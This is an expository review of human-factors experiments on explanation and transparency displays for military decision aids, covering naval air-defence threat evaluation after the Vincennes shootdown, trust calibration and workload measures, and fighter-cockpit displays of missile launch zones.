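# Experiments on explanation aids for time-pressured military targeting and intelligence analysis

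## What the experiments test and how they measure it

A decision aid is a system that gives an operator a cue, classification or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Military examples include software that labels radar contacts as friendly or hostile, marks possible vehicles in aerial imagery, or proposes a strike for an officer to approve. An explanation aid is any display that shows why the decision aid gave its output, by presenting its evidence, reasoning, confidence or likely causes of error. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, more often use the term transparency for how much a decision aid reveals of its plan, reasons and predictions. Since the 1990s, defence laboratories and universities have run experiments to test whether such displays help people decide, usually on simulated tasks and often with students as operators.

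Suppose software in a warship's operations room labels an approaching aircraft hostile, and an operator has about twenty seconds to accept or reject the label. Without an explanation, the operator can judge the label only by the radar picture and past experience with the software. An explanation lets the operator check the reasons for the label. If it shows that the label rests mostly on a missing transponder reply, and the operator knows that a nearby airliner has reported a broken transponder, the operator has a good reason to reject the label. But reading the explanation takes some of the twenty seconds and draws the operator's eyes away from the radar picture. A well-presented explanation may also make a wrong label more convincing.

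### Kinds of explanation

A bare cue is the word "hostile", or a box around a vehicle, with no supporting information. A statement of general reliability, such as "right in about nine cases out of ten", is the same for every aircraft. It helps the operator decide how much to rely on the aid overall, but not which of its outputs are wrong. A confidence value varies by case, and might be 95 per cent for one aircraft and 60 per cent for another. The evidence for one case is the information the label is based on, such as the aircraft's speed, altitude, route and radar emissions. The reasoning behind a recommendation shows how the aid reached it from that evidence, including which factors it used, how much weight each had and the expected result of following the advice. A three-level model from US Army research classifies transparency in a similar way.

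*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) distinguishes an aid's confidence from its reasoning. Both vary from case to case, but a confidence value is a statistical estimate and doesn't show how the aid works. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that recommended one of them. Some students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which their training had defined as 90 and 60 per cent. Low confidence was a reason to check the recommendation more closely, but it didn't show students what to check. The fuller transparency display could help with that, because if the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from a graph of its calculations, and an attentive student could spot the gap.

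People can also turn a confidence value into a rule of thumb. The same article describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots decided how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a confidence value for each case followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many of them simply disagreed with the aid whenever confidence was low. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so this rule helped on average, though it also meant rejecting the advice that was correct.

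### Accuracy, time and workload

An operator's decision to accept correct advice is a hit, and a decision to reject incorrect advice is a correct rejection. Accepting incorrect advice is misuse, and rejecting correct advice is disuse. Accuracy is the share of the operator's decisions that are hits or correct rejections, while reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right.

Some researchers define a hit more strictly. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) counts a hit only when a participant both accepted the correct plan and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. The aid sometimes recommended the right vehicle on the basis of faulty figures, and a participant who accepted the plan without noticing the fault scored no hit. A missing hit in this study therefore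 does not always indicate disuse, and its hit rates cannot be compared directly with those of studies that count acceptance alone.

Gegoff and colleagues and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* both calculated decision time from correct decisions only, so their averages exclude quick acceptances of wrong advice. Time limits also differ widely. Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per decision and the 2024 experiment allowed 25, while Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave students 8 seconds to act on an aid's advice about avoiding a ship collision. A limit creates time pressure only if it is shorter than the time the operator would otherwise take.

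Experiments usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 pairs of these dimensions, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times they chose it. The final score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15, so a dimension chosen in all five of its pairs makes up a third of the weighting, and one never chosen does not count.

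Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the scale she had helped to create. Many researchers skip the weighting and simply average or add the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX. Studies comparing it with the weighted version variously found it more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive. Hart also warned that a rating depends on what the person has just been doing, and that there is no agreed "redline" for when workload becomes too high. A five-point drop can support the claim that one display was easier to use than another in the same experiment, but it cannot show that the workload with either would be bearable on a long watch.

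Workload and performance do not always change together. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them over to automation. Greater use of automation was associated with better scores, but not with lower workload ratings.

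### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on an aid matches the reliance it warrants. Researchers can assess it overall, by comparing the share of advice a person accepts with the aid's reliability, or case by case, by checking whether the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

Many experiments also include a questionnaire with items such as "I trust the Recommender", which participants rate from 1 to 5. These ratings do not measure calibration, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes as a relation between trust and the system's actual capability. An average of 4.5 is reasonable for an excellent aid but dangerous for a poor one. The paper notes that much of the empirical work on explainable AI still records only a single general rating. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated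 when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so the typical test is to vary how trustworthy the aid is and see whether participants rely on it more when it is more trustworthy.

Ratings also predict behaviour only weakly. Pharmer and colleagues correlated students' trust in the collision-avoidance aid with how often they followed it, and found correlations of 0.45 in one experiment and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of another. At 0.45, differences in trust account for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. Ranes and colleagues found that neither aviators' general trust in automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. That result is less convincing by itself, because 17 participants are too few to rule out a modest link and handing over a cockpit task differs somewhat from accepting a recommendation.

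Behaviour can also change while trust ratings stay the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants answered each problem before and after seeing the aid's advice, so the researchers could directly measure how much they depended on it. Dependence rose in the group whose aid became more reliable and fell in the group whose aid became less reliable, but trust ratings did not change in either group. A researcher using only the questionnaire could easily have concluded that participants had not noticed the change in reliability.

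### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an aid gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. The same operator works through all 100 once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 85 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Correct advice rejected (disuse) | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
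| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 91 | 93 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Bias, c | −0.67 | −1.27 |

With the explanations, the operator makes two more correct decisions but accepts wrong advice six times instead of four. If one case of misuse does more than twice the harm of one case of disuse, the explanations have made things worse, because they add two cases of misuse and remove only four of disuse. They would also lower accuracy if the aid were right less than about 82 per cent of the time and the operator still accepted correct and wrong advice at the rates in the table.

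Signal detection theory separates two things that a plain accuracy score mixes together: how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and how ready they are to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas for psychologists. For advice from a decision aid, let H be the share of correct advice that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Then

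d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It gives 0 for a half, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. Under the theory, each recommendation seems more or less convincing to the operator, with some random variation, and the operator accepts any that passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between how convincing correct and wrong advice seem on average. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold. At zero the operator leans neither way, and the further c falls below zero, the more the operator leans towards accepting. In this simple form of the theory, correct and wrong advice each have a normal distribution of convincingness, and the two distributions are equally wide.

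In the example, H rises from 0.944 to 0.989 and F from 0.40 to 0.60. The operator becomes slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and much more willing to accept both. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a milder version of this pattern in real participants. With more transparency, they accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice, so both sensitivity and the bias towards agreeing increased.

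The invented figures also show that d′ can be sensitive to a single response. Only ten recommendations are wrong, and if the operator had accepted seven of them instead of six, d′ with explanations would have been 1.76, lower than without. This is one reason laboratory aids are often wrong more frequently than anyone would tolerate in service. The 2024 experiment set reliability at 75 per cent partly to collect enough errors for the statistics.

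Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because they make z infinite. The usual remedy, which the 2024 experiment applied, is to add or subtract half a case. With 90 correct and 10 wrong recommendations, an operator who accepted all of them would have a d′ of about 0.89 after this correction, despite not distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones.

Overall calibration can worsen even when d′ improves. With explanations, the operator's sensitivity rises, but the number of recommendations accepted goes from 89 to 95 out of 100, which is further from the aid's 90 per cent reliability. A perfect match does not guarantee good decisions either. Someone who accepted 90 per cent of the advice at random would make about 82 correct decisions in 100, compared with 90 for someone who accepted all of it.

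### Comparing conditions

In a between-subjects design, each participant works in only one condition. Gegoff and colleagues divided 193 people into four groups, each with its own combination of transparency and reliability. This design needs many participants because chance differences between the groups make the effect of the conditions harder to detect. In a within-subjects design, each participant works in every condition and their results are compared across conditions, which suits studies of people who are hard to recruit, such as pilots. The drawback is carry-over, where working in one condition affects performance in the next. Participants get better with practice, and someone who has used an explanation display may have learned from it how the aid goes wrong and will still know this when the display is gone. Researchers vary the order of the conditions so that practice does not favour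 one of them, but participants still keep what they have learned. Some studies combine the two designs. In the 2024 experiment, every student worked with both low and high transparency, but only about half saw confidence values.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs three conditions: no aid, the aid alone, and the aid with the explanation. Suppose the operator in the invented example makes 80 right decisions without the aid, the aid adds 11, and the explanation adds 2 more. A study that compared only the first and third conditions would find a gain of 13, but could not determine how much of it came from the explanation. If a study left out the unaided condition, it would find the gain of 2 but could not show whether operators do better by themselves. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their experiment, where participants had only 20 practice trials without the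 aid.

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment also has to keep the aid itself the same. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students that the collision-avoidance aid took the rules of navigation into account. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, which went against those rules, students complied 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues credit the more transparent instructions, but they had also changed the algorithm, which ignored the rules in the earlier study. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the instructions or the new algorithm raised compliance. Their second experiment avoided this problem by giving all 56 students the same recommendations and showing half of them a confidence value as well. Students complied with turn advice 75.3 per cent of the time with the value and 72.2 per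 cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When an aid displays evidence such as an aircraft's speed and altitude, an operator can use that evidence to reach a decision while ignoring the aid's recommendation. To separate this benefit from better use of the recommendation, an experiment needs a fourth condition in which operators see only the evidence.

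## Air-defence displays that show the evidence for a threat

A warship's air-defence team works in the combat information centre and judges which nearby aircraft are hostile. Radar gives each aircraft's speed, altitude and course. Other receivers pick up the aircraft's own radar emissions, which help identify its type. The ship also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, and a reply from the aircraft's transponder can mark it as friendly or neutral. *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes the task as determining a target's intent, capability and opportunity. Intent is the hardest of these to determine because no sensor measures it. An aircraft that descends towards the ship and ignores radio warnings could be attacking, or it could be an airliner in distress with a broken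 radio.

Geography can leave the team very little time. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999) point out in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that in the Persian Gulf a potentially hostile aircraft is often close enough to fire at the ship while still in its own country's airspace. Under the rules of engagement, however, the team has to check that the aircraft has left that airspace before warning it. Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, tested a way of displaying the uncertainty in sensor data. They chose an air-defence scenario because expert operators have only a few minutes to identify an object, and a late or wrong decision has severe consequences.

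### The Vincennes and the TADMUS programme

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending when it was climbing. A year earlier, the crew of another US warship, the Stark, had failed to recognise a real threat. After a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress may have contributed to the Vincennes error, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its products included a prototype decision support system for the two people who make the ship's combat decisions, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

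The researchers first observed experienced officers working through simulated scenarios with existing consoles. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers confused contact numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of an aircraft after new information had contradicted it. An earlier analysis of how such officers assess situations had found that 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something familiar. In another 12 per cent, they constructed a story to explain events that matched nothing they knew. The designers built some windows for quick matching and others for constructing explanations, which takes longer.

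### What the windows showed

In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed an early set of designs to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers, who had served for 18 years on average. He asked which designs they preferred and how they would use them, but did not measure performance. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the later version that teams used in simulated combat in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

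Rummel's version of the track profile plotted an aircraft's altitude, speed or range over the previous 12 minutes. The later version added the area from which the aircraft could fire at the ship and the area that the ship's own weapons could reach. With existing consoles, an officer had to remember earlier altitude readings and compare them with the current one. The profile made a climb or descent visible at a glance, which addressed one of the errors made aboard the Vincennes.

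The comparison with norms showed how closely an aircraft matched known types. One of Rummel's three designs was a grid with a column for each type, such as airliner or fighter, and a row for each characteristic, such as speed or place of origin. Each cell showed a fit, a misfit or uncertainty. For example, the speed range for light aircraft was 200 to 500 knots with a tolerance of 100, so 553 knots was marked uncertain rather than a misfit. The later version had only two columns, threat and non-threat. An officer could move the cursor over the entry for radar emissions and read that the radar was a Cyrano IV, which belongs to the F-1 fighter, and that the threat was an Exocet missile. Before, the officer had to ask the electronic warfare operator for this information.

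A third window showed the evidence for competing hypotheses about an aircraft's intent, which in Rummel's example were attack, harassment and distress. The evidence for an attack was that the aircraft was descending and accelerating, had taken off from a hostile site, had ignored warnings, was probably a fighter and was off the commercial routes. Below the evidence, the window listed the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept each hypothesis. To accept attack, the officer had to assume one failure, in the aircraft's fire-control radar, while distress required assuming three separate failures, in the IFF transponder, the radio and the navigation equipment. One version of the window hid evidence common to all three hypotheses, such as the descent, because it could not help an officer choose between them.

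This early design left out evidence against a hypothesis because the designers expected such evidence either to eliminate the hypothesis or to appear as support for another one. The later version, a window called the basis for assessment, showed the system's conclusion, threat or non-threat, with lists of supporting evidence, counter-evidence and assumptions. Hutchins and colleagues expected the full list to make officers less likely to notice only what confirmed their first impression, and so less likely to fire on a friendly aircraft.

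The remaining windows summarised an aircraft's current readings, ranked all contacts by priority, and showed when to take the actions that the ship's orders required, such as warnings and jamming. The designers said they wanted to support officers' reasoning rather than automate it, but the system was still a decision aid in this report's sense because it classified and ranked aircraft. Its explanation aid was the basis-for-assessment window, which an officer who doubted a ranking could open to see the reasons for it.

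### The 1996 evaluation

Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre in San Diego. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the new system added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many aircraft appeared in a short time, a good number of them ambiguous. Before the test, the teams trained on both set-ups and ran two practice scenarios.

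At set times during each scenario, the researchers asked the officers which contacts most needed attention and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the system named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios. There was no difference late in the scenarios, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were then obvious on any display. Recognizing critical contacts early still gives a team more time and more options.

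Teams with the system were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Teams with and without it did not differ in how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with fire-control radar, both of which can provoke the other side. Morrison and colleagues had predicted that better-informed teams would take such steps later, and they suggest that a commander with a clear picture might reasonably hold back, but the lack of a difference does not support their prediction. Experts scored these actions with a modified version of an index of team performance. Three years later, Johnston and colleagues called adequate agreement between raters on that index "a major challenge" and described their efforts to redesign it, which leaves some doubt about the 1996 scores.

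Teams with the system talked less. The clearest drop was in messages that passed on sensor data, which the officers could now read for themselves. According to the paper's summary, teams also sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no overall difference in that category. Within that category, teams with the system asked less often about speed, altitude and radar emissions, and somewhat more often about ambiguous orders, though the increase was not statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers with the system referred to contacts more precisely, which may have prompted teammates to query vague orders.

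The statistical evidence for these effects is weak. For the drop in sensor-data messages, the test statistic was 2.16, just above the 2.13 needed for significance. The test also appears to use 16 paired comparisons from only eight teams, and two results from the same team are not fully independent.

Officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66 per cent of the time, mostly to the upper half of the screen, which held the track profile and other displays for quick decisions. Officers said that the evidence lists, in the lower half, helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read. They also rated the lists highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the paper does not count such attacks with and without the system, so this rating reflects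 the officers' expectation.

Officers disliked the window that showed the comparison with norms and did not use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. Yet the window may have produced one of the system's measured benefits. Its cursor read-out gave the system's summary of radar emissions, and teams with the system needed fewer clarifications about those emissions.

The experiment cannot show whether explanations helped, because the system that gave officers the evidence for each assessment also gave them better graphs, labelled readings, reminders of required actions and a priority list. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the windows separately. The early lead in spotting critical contacts could have come entirely from the priority list. They also do not report how often officers accepted or rejected the system's classifications, or what happened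 when a classification was wrong, so their results contain no rates of hits or misuse. In their summary they credit the system with lower workload, but they report no measurements of it.

Johnston and colleagues planned a final TADMUS experiment that would measure workload. It would compare eight six-person teams using standard displays with eight teams using the decision support system, and everyone would complete the NASA-TLX after each of four 30-minute scenarios. Eye-tracking would show which windows the tactical action officer used at critical moments. The teams with the system would also receive more than five hours of training in decision-making and teamwork, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the display from that of the training. Five teams had used the system without this training in 1998, mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure.

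### Which cues officers use

Navy officers who tried the basis for assessment thought its method of rating and ranking threats was too simple. The Navy followed up with a series of studies, which Liebhaber and Feher (2002) summarise in *Air Threat Assessment*. The participants were Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea. The researchers identified 18 cues, and each participant typically used 6 to 13 of them. The six most important, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air route and its radar emissions.

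Participants seemed to start with a guess about the type of aircraft and then check the cues against what that type would normally do. They gave a lower threat rating to an aircraft that behaved as expected. When a cue did not fit, there was no sign that they abandoned their initial guess. In about 36 per cent of such cases, they explained the cue in a way that fit the guess. A single conflicting cue among the top six was often enough to change the threat rating. The number of cues they examined made no difference to the rating.

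These habits are an argument for showing counter-evidence, because officers who keep their first guess need a reason to question it. The same habits mean that a list of evidence may not be enough, because officers can read every item and explain away any that don't fit their first guess.

Liebhaber and Feher describe a threat-rating program that copies the officers' method. It starts from a baseline for the type of aircraft and adds or subtracts an amount for each cue, on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program reads the six main cues first and continues to the others only if one of these is unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, so the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation. The reported p-value of 0.022 implies that the correlation used only about ten pairs of ratings.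 Agreement with officers is also a limited test, because a program that copies their judgement may copy their mistakes.

Liebhaber and Feher recommend a window next to the aircraft's symbol on the map. It would show the threat rating and how it had changed over time. The rating would be high, medium or low, because officers felt that a number implied false precision. Below the rating, the window would list every cue the program had used, with its current value, in order of importance. A bar to the left of a cue would show how much it raised the threat rating, and a bar to the right how much it lowered it. In their example, an aircraft's altitude and its radar emissions both raise the rating, and altitude has the longer bar because it contributes more.

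Putting origin and IFF at the top of the list matches the way officers work, but it does not stop them from relying too heavily on the first few cues. The bars address this weakness, because a very short bar beside the top cue would show that it had hardly affected the rating in this case. The guidelines draw on the cue studies, other research on displays and officers' stated preferences. Liebhaber and Feher call for a usability study to refine the design, and they give no evidence that officers classify aircraft better with the bars than without them.

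### A missile-interception game

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) tested individual explanations rather than a whole system, on a much simpler task. The 180 participants, aged 18 to 34 and recruited online, played a game in which they defended cities by shooting down falling missiles. Three missiles appeared every four or five seconds, and 30 per cent of them were not heading for a city. Moving clouds hid part of the screen. An aiming aid that was 80 per cent reliable could move the crosshair, and the player could take over at any time.

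Each of six groups of players saw a different explanation. The designs followed the three-level transparency model from US Army research. Everyone played without help, with only the aiming aid, with only the explanation, and with both. The table gives the change from unaided play to play with only the explanation. Recall is the share of threatening missiles that the player hit, and precision is the share of hit missiles that were threatening.

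| Explanation | What players saw | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | Red triangles on threats, green polygons on other missiles | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Priority numbers | Numbers showing which missiles to hit first | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Priority squares | Red squares, larger and more solid for more urgent threats | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Missile paths | Lines showing where the missiles were heading | +0.03 | +0.05 |
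| Planned sequence | Lines joining targets in the aid's intended order | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Performance graph | Current performance and whether it was improving | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Recall and precision both differed significantly between the groups. Players who saw the planned sequence had significantly lower recall than every other group except the one with threat shapes. Priority numbers and missile paths gave the largest gains in precision, and precision was significantly higher with either of them than with threat shapes or the planned sequence. Priority squares helped players hit more threats but hardly changed the share of their hits that were on threats.

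Neither workload nor self-rated awareness of the situation differed significantly between the groups, with or without the aiming aid. Daronnat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that displays that described the situation raised workload compared with displays that showed players what to do. They also report in the results that players with threat shapes trusted the aiming aid less than players with the planned sequence, but state the opposite in the discussion. The group with the planned sequence left the aiming aid in control for longer than three of the other groups. This could reflect better-calibrated trust or simple deference. The total time in control cannot distinguish between them because it does not show whether players intervened when the aid was wrong.

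The four kinds of session could have separated the effect of an explanation from that of the aid, which the TADMUS evaluation could not do. But the significance tests compare the six groups with each other, not play with the aid alone against play with the aid and an explanation. All six groups scored higher with the aiming aid than without it, whether or not they saw an explanation. Everyone played the unaided session first, so practice may account for some of the gains in the table, though it cannot easily explain the differences between groups.

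A missile in the game is a threat if its path ends at a city, so a line showing the path comes close to giving the answer, which may be why the best displays succeeded. A ship's officers can infer much less from an aircraft's path. An airliner on a commercial route may fly directly towards a warship, as Flight 655 did, and the officers must use its origin, altitude and signals to judge what its pilot intends. They may have a few minutes to do so, while the players had a few seconds per missile and little chance to read a list of evidence.

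## Explanatory displays for fighter pilots

A ship's officers work as a team to judge whether an aircraft is a threat, but a fighter pilot may have to do this alone while flying. In combat beyond visual range, pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can see only on a display, and their opponents can do the same to them. In the 1990s, British researchers tested cockpit displays that explained why an aircraft was dangerous.

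The displays relied on data fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture. The researchers chose to explain the threat and leave the decision to the pilot, rather than add software that advised the pilot what to do. They hoped this would make decisions faster or more accurate while keeping the pilot involved.

Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, summarise a September 1994 workshop in Cambridge for aircrew, cockpit designers and artificial intelligence specialists. The aircrew said that a decision aid should give them information related to the criteria they used to decide, and they did not want to be reduced to pushing buttons. They would accept an "electronic crewmember" as long as it did not surprise them and they stayed in charge. Taylor and Reising add that missions were becoming so complex, and crews so small, that pilots would probably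 need some automated help beyond this.

### Why a missile's reach makes an aircraft a threat

A missile engagement zone is the airspace in which a missile can engage a target. A success envelope is the set of positions from which a launch would probably hit. The later British experiments used the term launch success zone for much the same thing.

The size of the zone depends on where the target is going as well as on the missile. Suppose a missile flies at an average speed v for at most T seconds, and its target flies straight at a lower speed u. The greatest distance from which a launch can succeed is then

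(v + u) × T if the target is flying towards the launch point

(v − u) × T if the target is flying away from it

A missile that flies at 900 metres per second for 50 seconds can hit a target approaching at 300 metres per second from 60 km away, but one fleeing at the same speed from only 30 km. In this simplified model, the successful launch positions fill a circle with a radius of 45 km, centred 15 km ahead of the target. Real zones are less regular because missiles slow after their motors burn out, altitude affects drag, and targets turn. A launch from very close range can also fail.

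In a hypothetical example, a pilot faces three hostile aircraft:

| Aircraft | Distance from the pilot | Reach of its missile on the pilot's present course | Could it hit the pilot now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 km | 15 km | No |
| B | 50 km | 60 km | Yes |
| C | 40 km | 35 km | No |

Aircraft B is the greatest threat although it is the farthest away. A pilot who sees only each aircraft's type, speed and direction has to remember which missile each type carries and estimate that missile's range. A text explanation could state that the pilot is inside the zone B's missile can reach. A graphic could show this zone for all three aircraft, so the pilot would also see that C needs to come only 5 km closer before it can fire.

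The graphic can also help the pilot choose what to do next. If B carries the missile in the formulas, a pilot 50 km away who quickly turned and fled would be well beyond its 30 km reach.

### Text, graphics or both

The first British study compared four displays in simulated scenarios that the researchers developed in discussions with Royal Air Force aircrew. The control display gave the threat's type, speed and direction. The other three added information about the hostile aircraft's engagement zone and success envelope, as text, graphics or both. In one experiment, participants picked the greatest threat among three hostile aircraft. In the other, they judged whether an explanation for a single hostile aircraft was correct.

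Participants failed to identify the wrong explanations when they were presented as text. The researchers concluded that the text lacked transparency, meaning that it did not let people assess the system's accuracy. A likely reason is that a sentence such as "inside missile range" sounds equally plausible whether it is true or false, and a pilot can check it only by working out the missile's range. A drawn zone gives the pilot more to check. For example, a zone that reached farther behind the pilot's aircraft than ahead of it would look wrong to anyone who knew how missiles behave.

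This was an unusually direct test of whether people can spot a wrong explanation. But judging the explanation was the participants' only task. A pilot in combat would have less time to examine an explanation and less reason to suspect it was wrong.

The study also compared low-trust and high-trust conditions. Participants in the low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions and rated their own awareness of the situation lower. Low trust impaired decisions most when the explanation was text only, perhaps because participants who doubted the text had no quick way to check it and so could neither use it with confidence nor safely ignore it.

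The researchers do not explain in the study's abstract how they created the two trust conditions. If they randomly assigned participants and made one group distrust the system, the distrust caused the poorer decisions. If they grouped participants by their trust ratings, the poorer decisions may instead have come from people who found the task difficult and therefore trusted the system less.

The abstract also gives no sample size and no accuracy rates, response times or trust ratings for the four displays. It does not report whether any explanation led to more correct choices than the control display, or whether text and graphics together worked better than graphics alone. The evidence therefore favours graphics over text for exposing errors, but does not show that either improved the choice of the greatest threat.

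One strength of comparing text with graphics is that the two apparently carried the same information, since the researchers described the combined display as redundant. Any difference in results between them would then come mainly from the form of the explanation. The control display left out the information about missiles, so a comparison with it would mix the effect of explaining a threat with the effect of knowing more about it.

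### The cost to memory

Participants remembered the hostile aircraft less well with explanations than with only the control display. Reading the explanation may have drawn their attention away from the aircraft. Alternatively, they may have made less effort to remember details because the display already provided an interpretation of them.

In *Designing information fusion for the encoding of visual-spatial information*, Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2008) found evidence for the second possibility, though they tested fused displays rather than explanations. Their first experiment used a realistic simulator of a future jet cockpit at the defence company QinetiQ in Farnborough. Six pilots, each with at least ten years of flight experience, flew 12 missions in which they estimated where one, two or three fixed locations were on a map. A second aircraft flew 10 nautical miles away and shared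 its radar information. Each aircraft's radar showed the direction of a location but not its distance.

With the unfused display, pilots saw a line from each aircraft towards the location and had to note where the lines crossed. The lines appeared for two seconds and then vanished for eight. With the fused display, software combined the readings and marked the estimated position with a small square that stayed on the screen. Pilots touched the screen to record their own estimates at several points in each mission and later had to recall the locations.

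The pilots had more trouble remembering locations they had seen on the fused display, and the same problem appeared in a second experiment under laboratory conditions. In a third experiment, Waldron and colleagues improved memory by limiting how long the fused information was available. This suggests that people remember less when they can rely on the screen to hold the information. The effect can occur without a cluttered display, since the fused display was the easier one to read.

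A pilot who forgets where an aircraft was may still make equally good decisions by checking the display again. Forgetting matters more if the display fails or if the pilot has to look away from it to fly.

Stedmon and Selcon tested whether pilots needed to see the whole launch success zone. They compared the full format, developed at the British government's defence laboratory in Farnborough, with simpler ones. Their first experiment tried formats with a single axis and with two axes, and their second tried a circle. They measured response times, errors and memory, and used the Situational Awareness Rating Technique. This is a questionnaire on which people rate the demands on their attention, the attention they have available and their understanding of the situation. The usual formula is

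awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A display that improves understanding can therefore leave the score unchanged if it demands more attention. Stedmon and Selcon concluded that the simpler formats might be useful in future moving displays. Their abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how much time or memory these formats save, if any. A simpler format can also leave out part of the explanation for a threat. For the missile in the earlier example, a circle centred on the pilot's aircraft would have to either exaggerate the danger from behind or understate the danger from ahead.

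### Pilots against each other

*Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (Bunting, Selcon and colleagues, 1997) tested the idea in simulated combat. Military pilots fought each other beyond visual range using a head-down display, a cockpit screen they looked down to read. One version showed the launch success zones of both the pilot's own aircraft and the enemy's, another showed only the enemy's, and a control version showed neither. The zones changed as the aircraft moved.

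Pilots attacked best and understood the situation better when the display showed both sets of zones. They evaded attacks more successfully when it showed only the enemy's zones. The abstract does not give the number of pilots, the scores for each display or the size of the differences, and it mentions no ratings of trust or workload.

The attack result is easy to understand, because a pilot's own zone shows when a missile is likely to hit. The evasion result is more surprising. Pilots evaded less successfully with both sets of zones displayed than with the enemy's zones alone, even though seeing both gave them a better understanding of the situation. The extra zone may have made the enemy's harder to read. It may also have encouraged pilots to hold their course until they could fire, which would have kept them within the enemy's reach for longer.

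The design of the fights could also have contributed to this pattern, because when one pilot's attack succeeds, the other's evasion fails. If both pilots used the same display, a display that improved attacks would tend to make evasion look worse, even if it did not impair a pilot's ability to evade. If they used different displays, each pilot's result would depend partly on what the other could see. The abstract does not specify which displays the researchers paired. In either case, the two results from a fight are not independent, and differences in skill between opponents add further variation.

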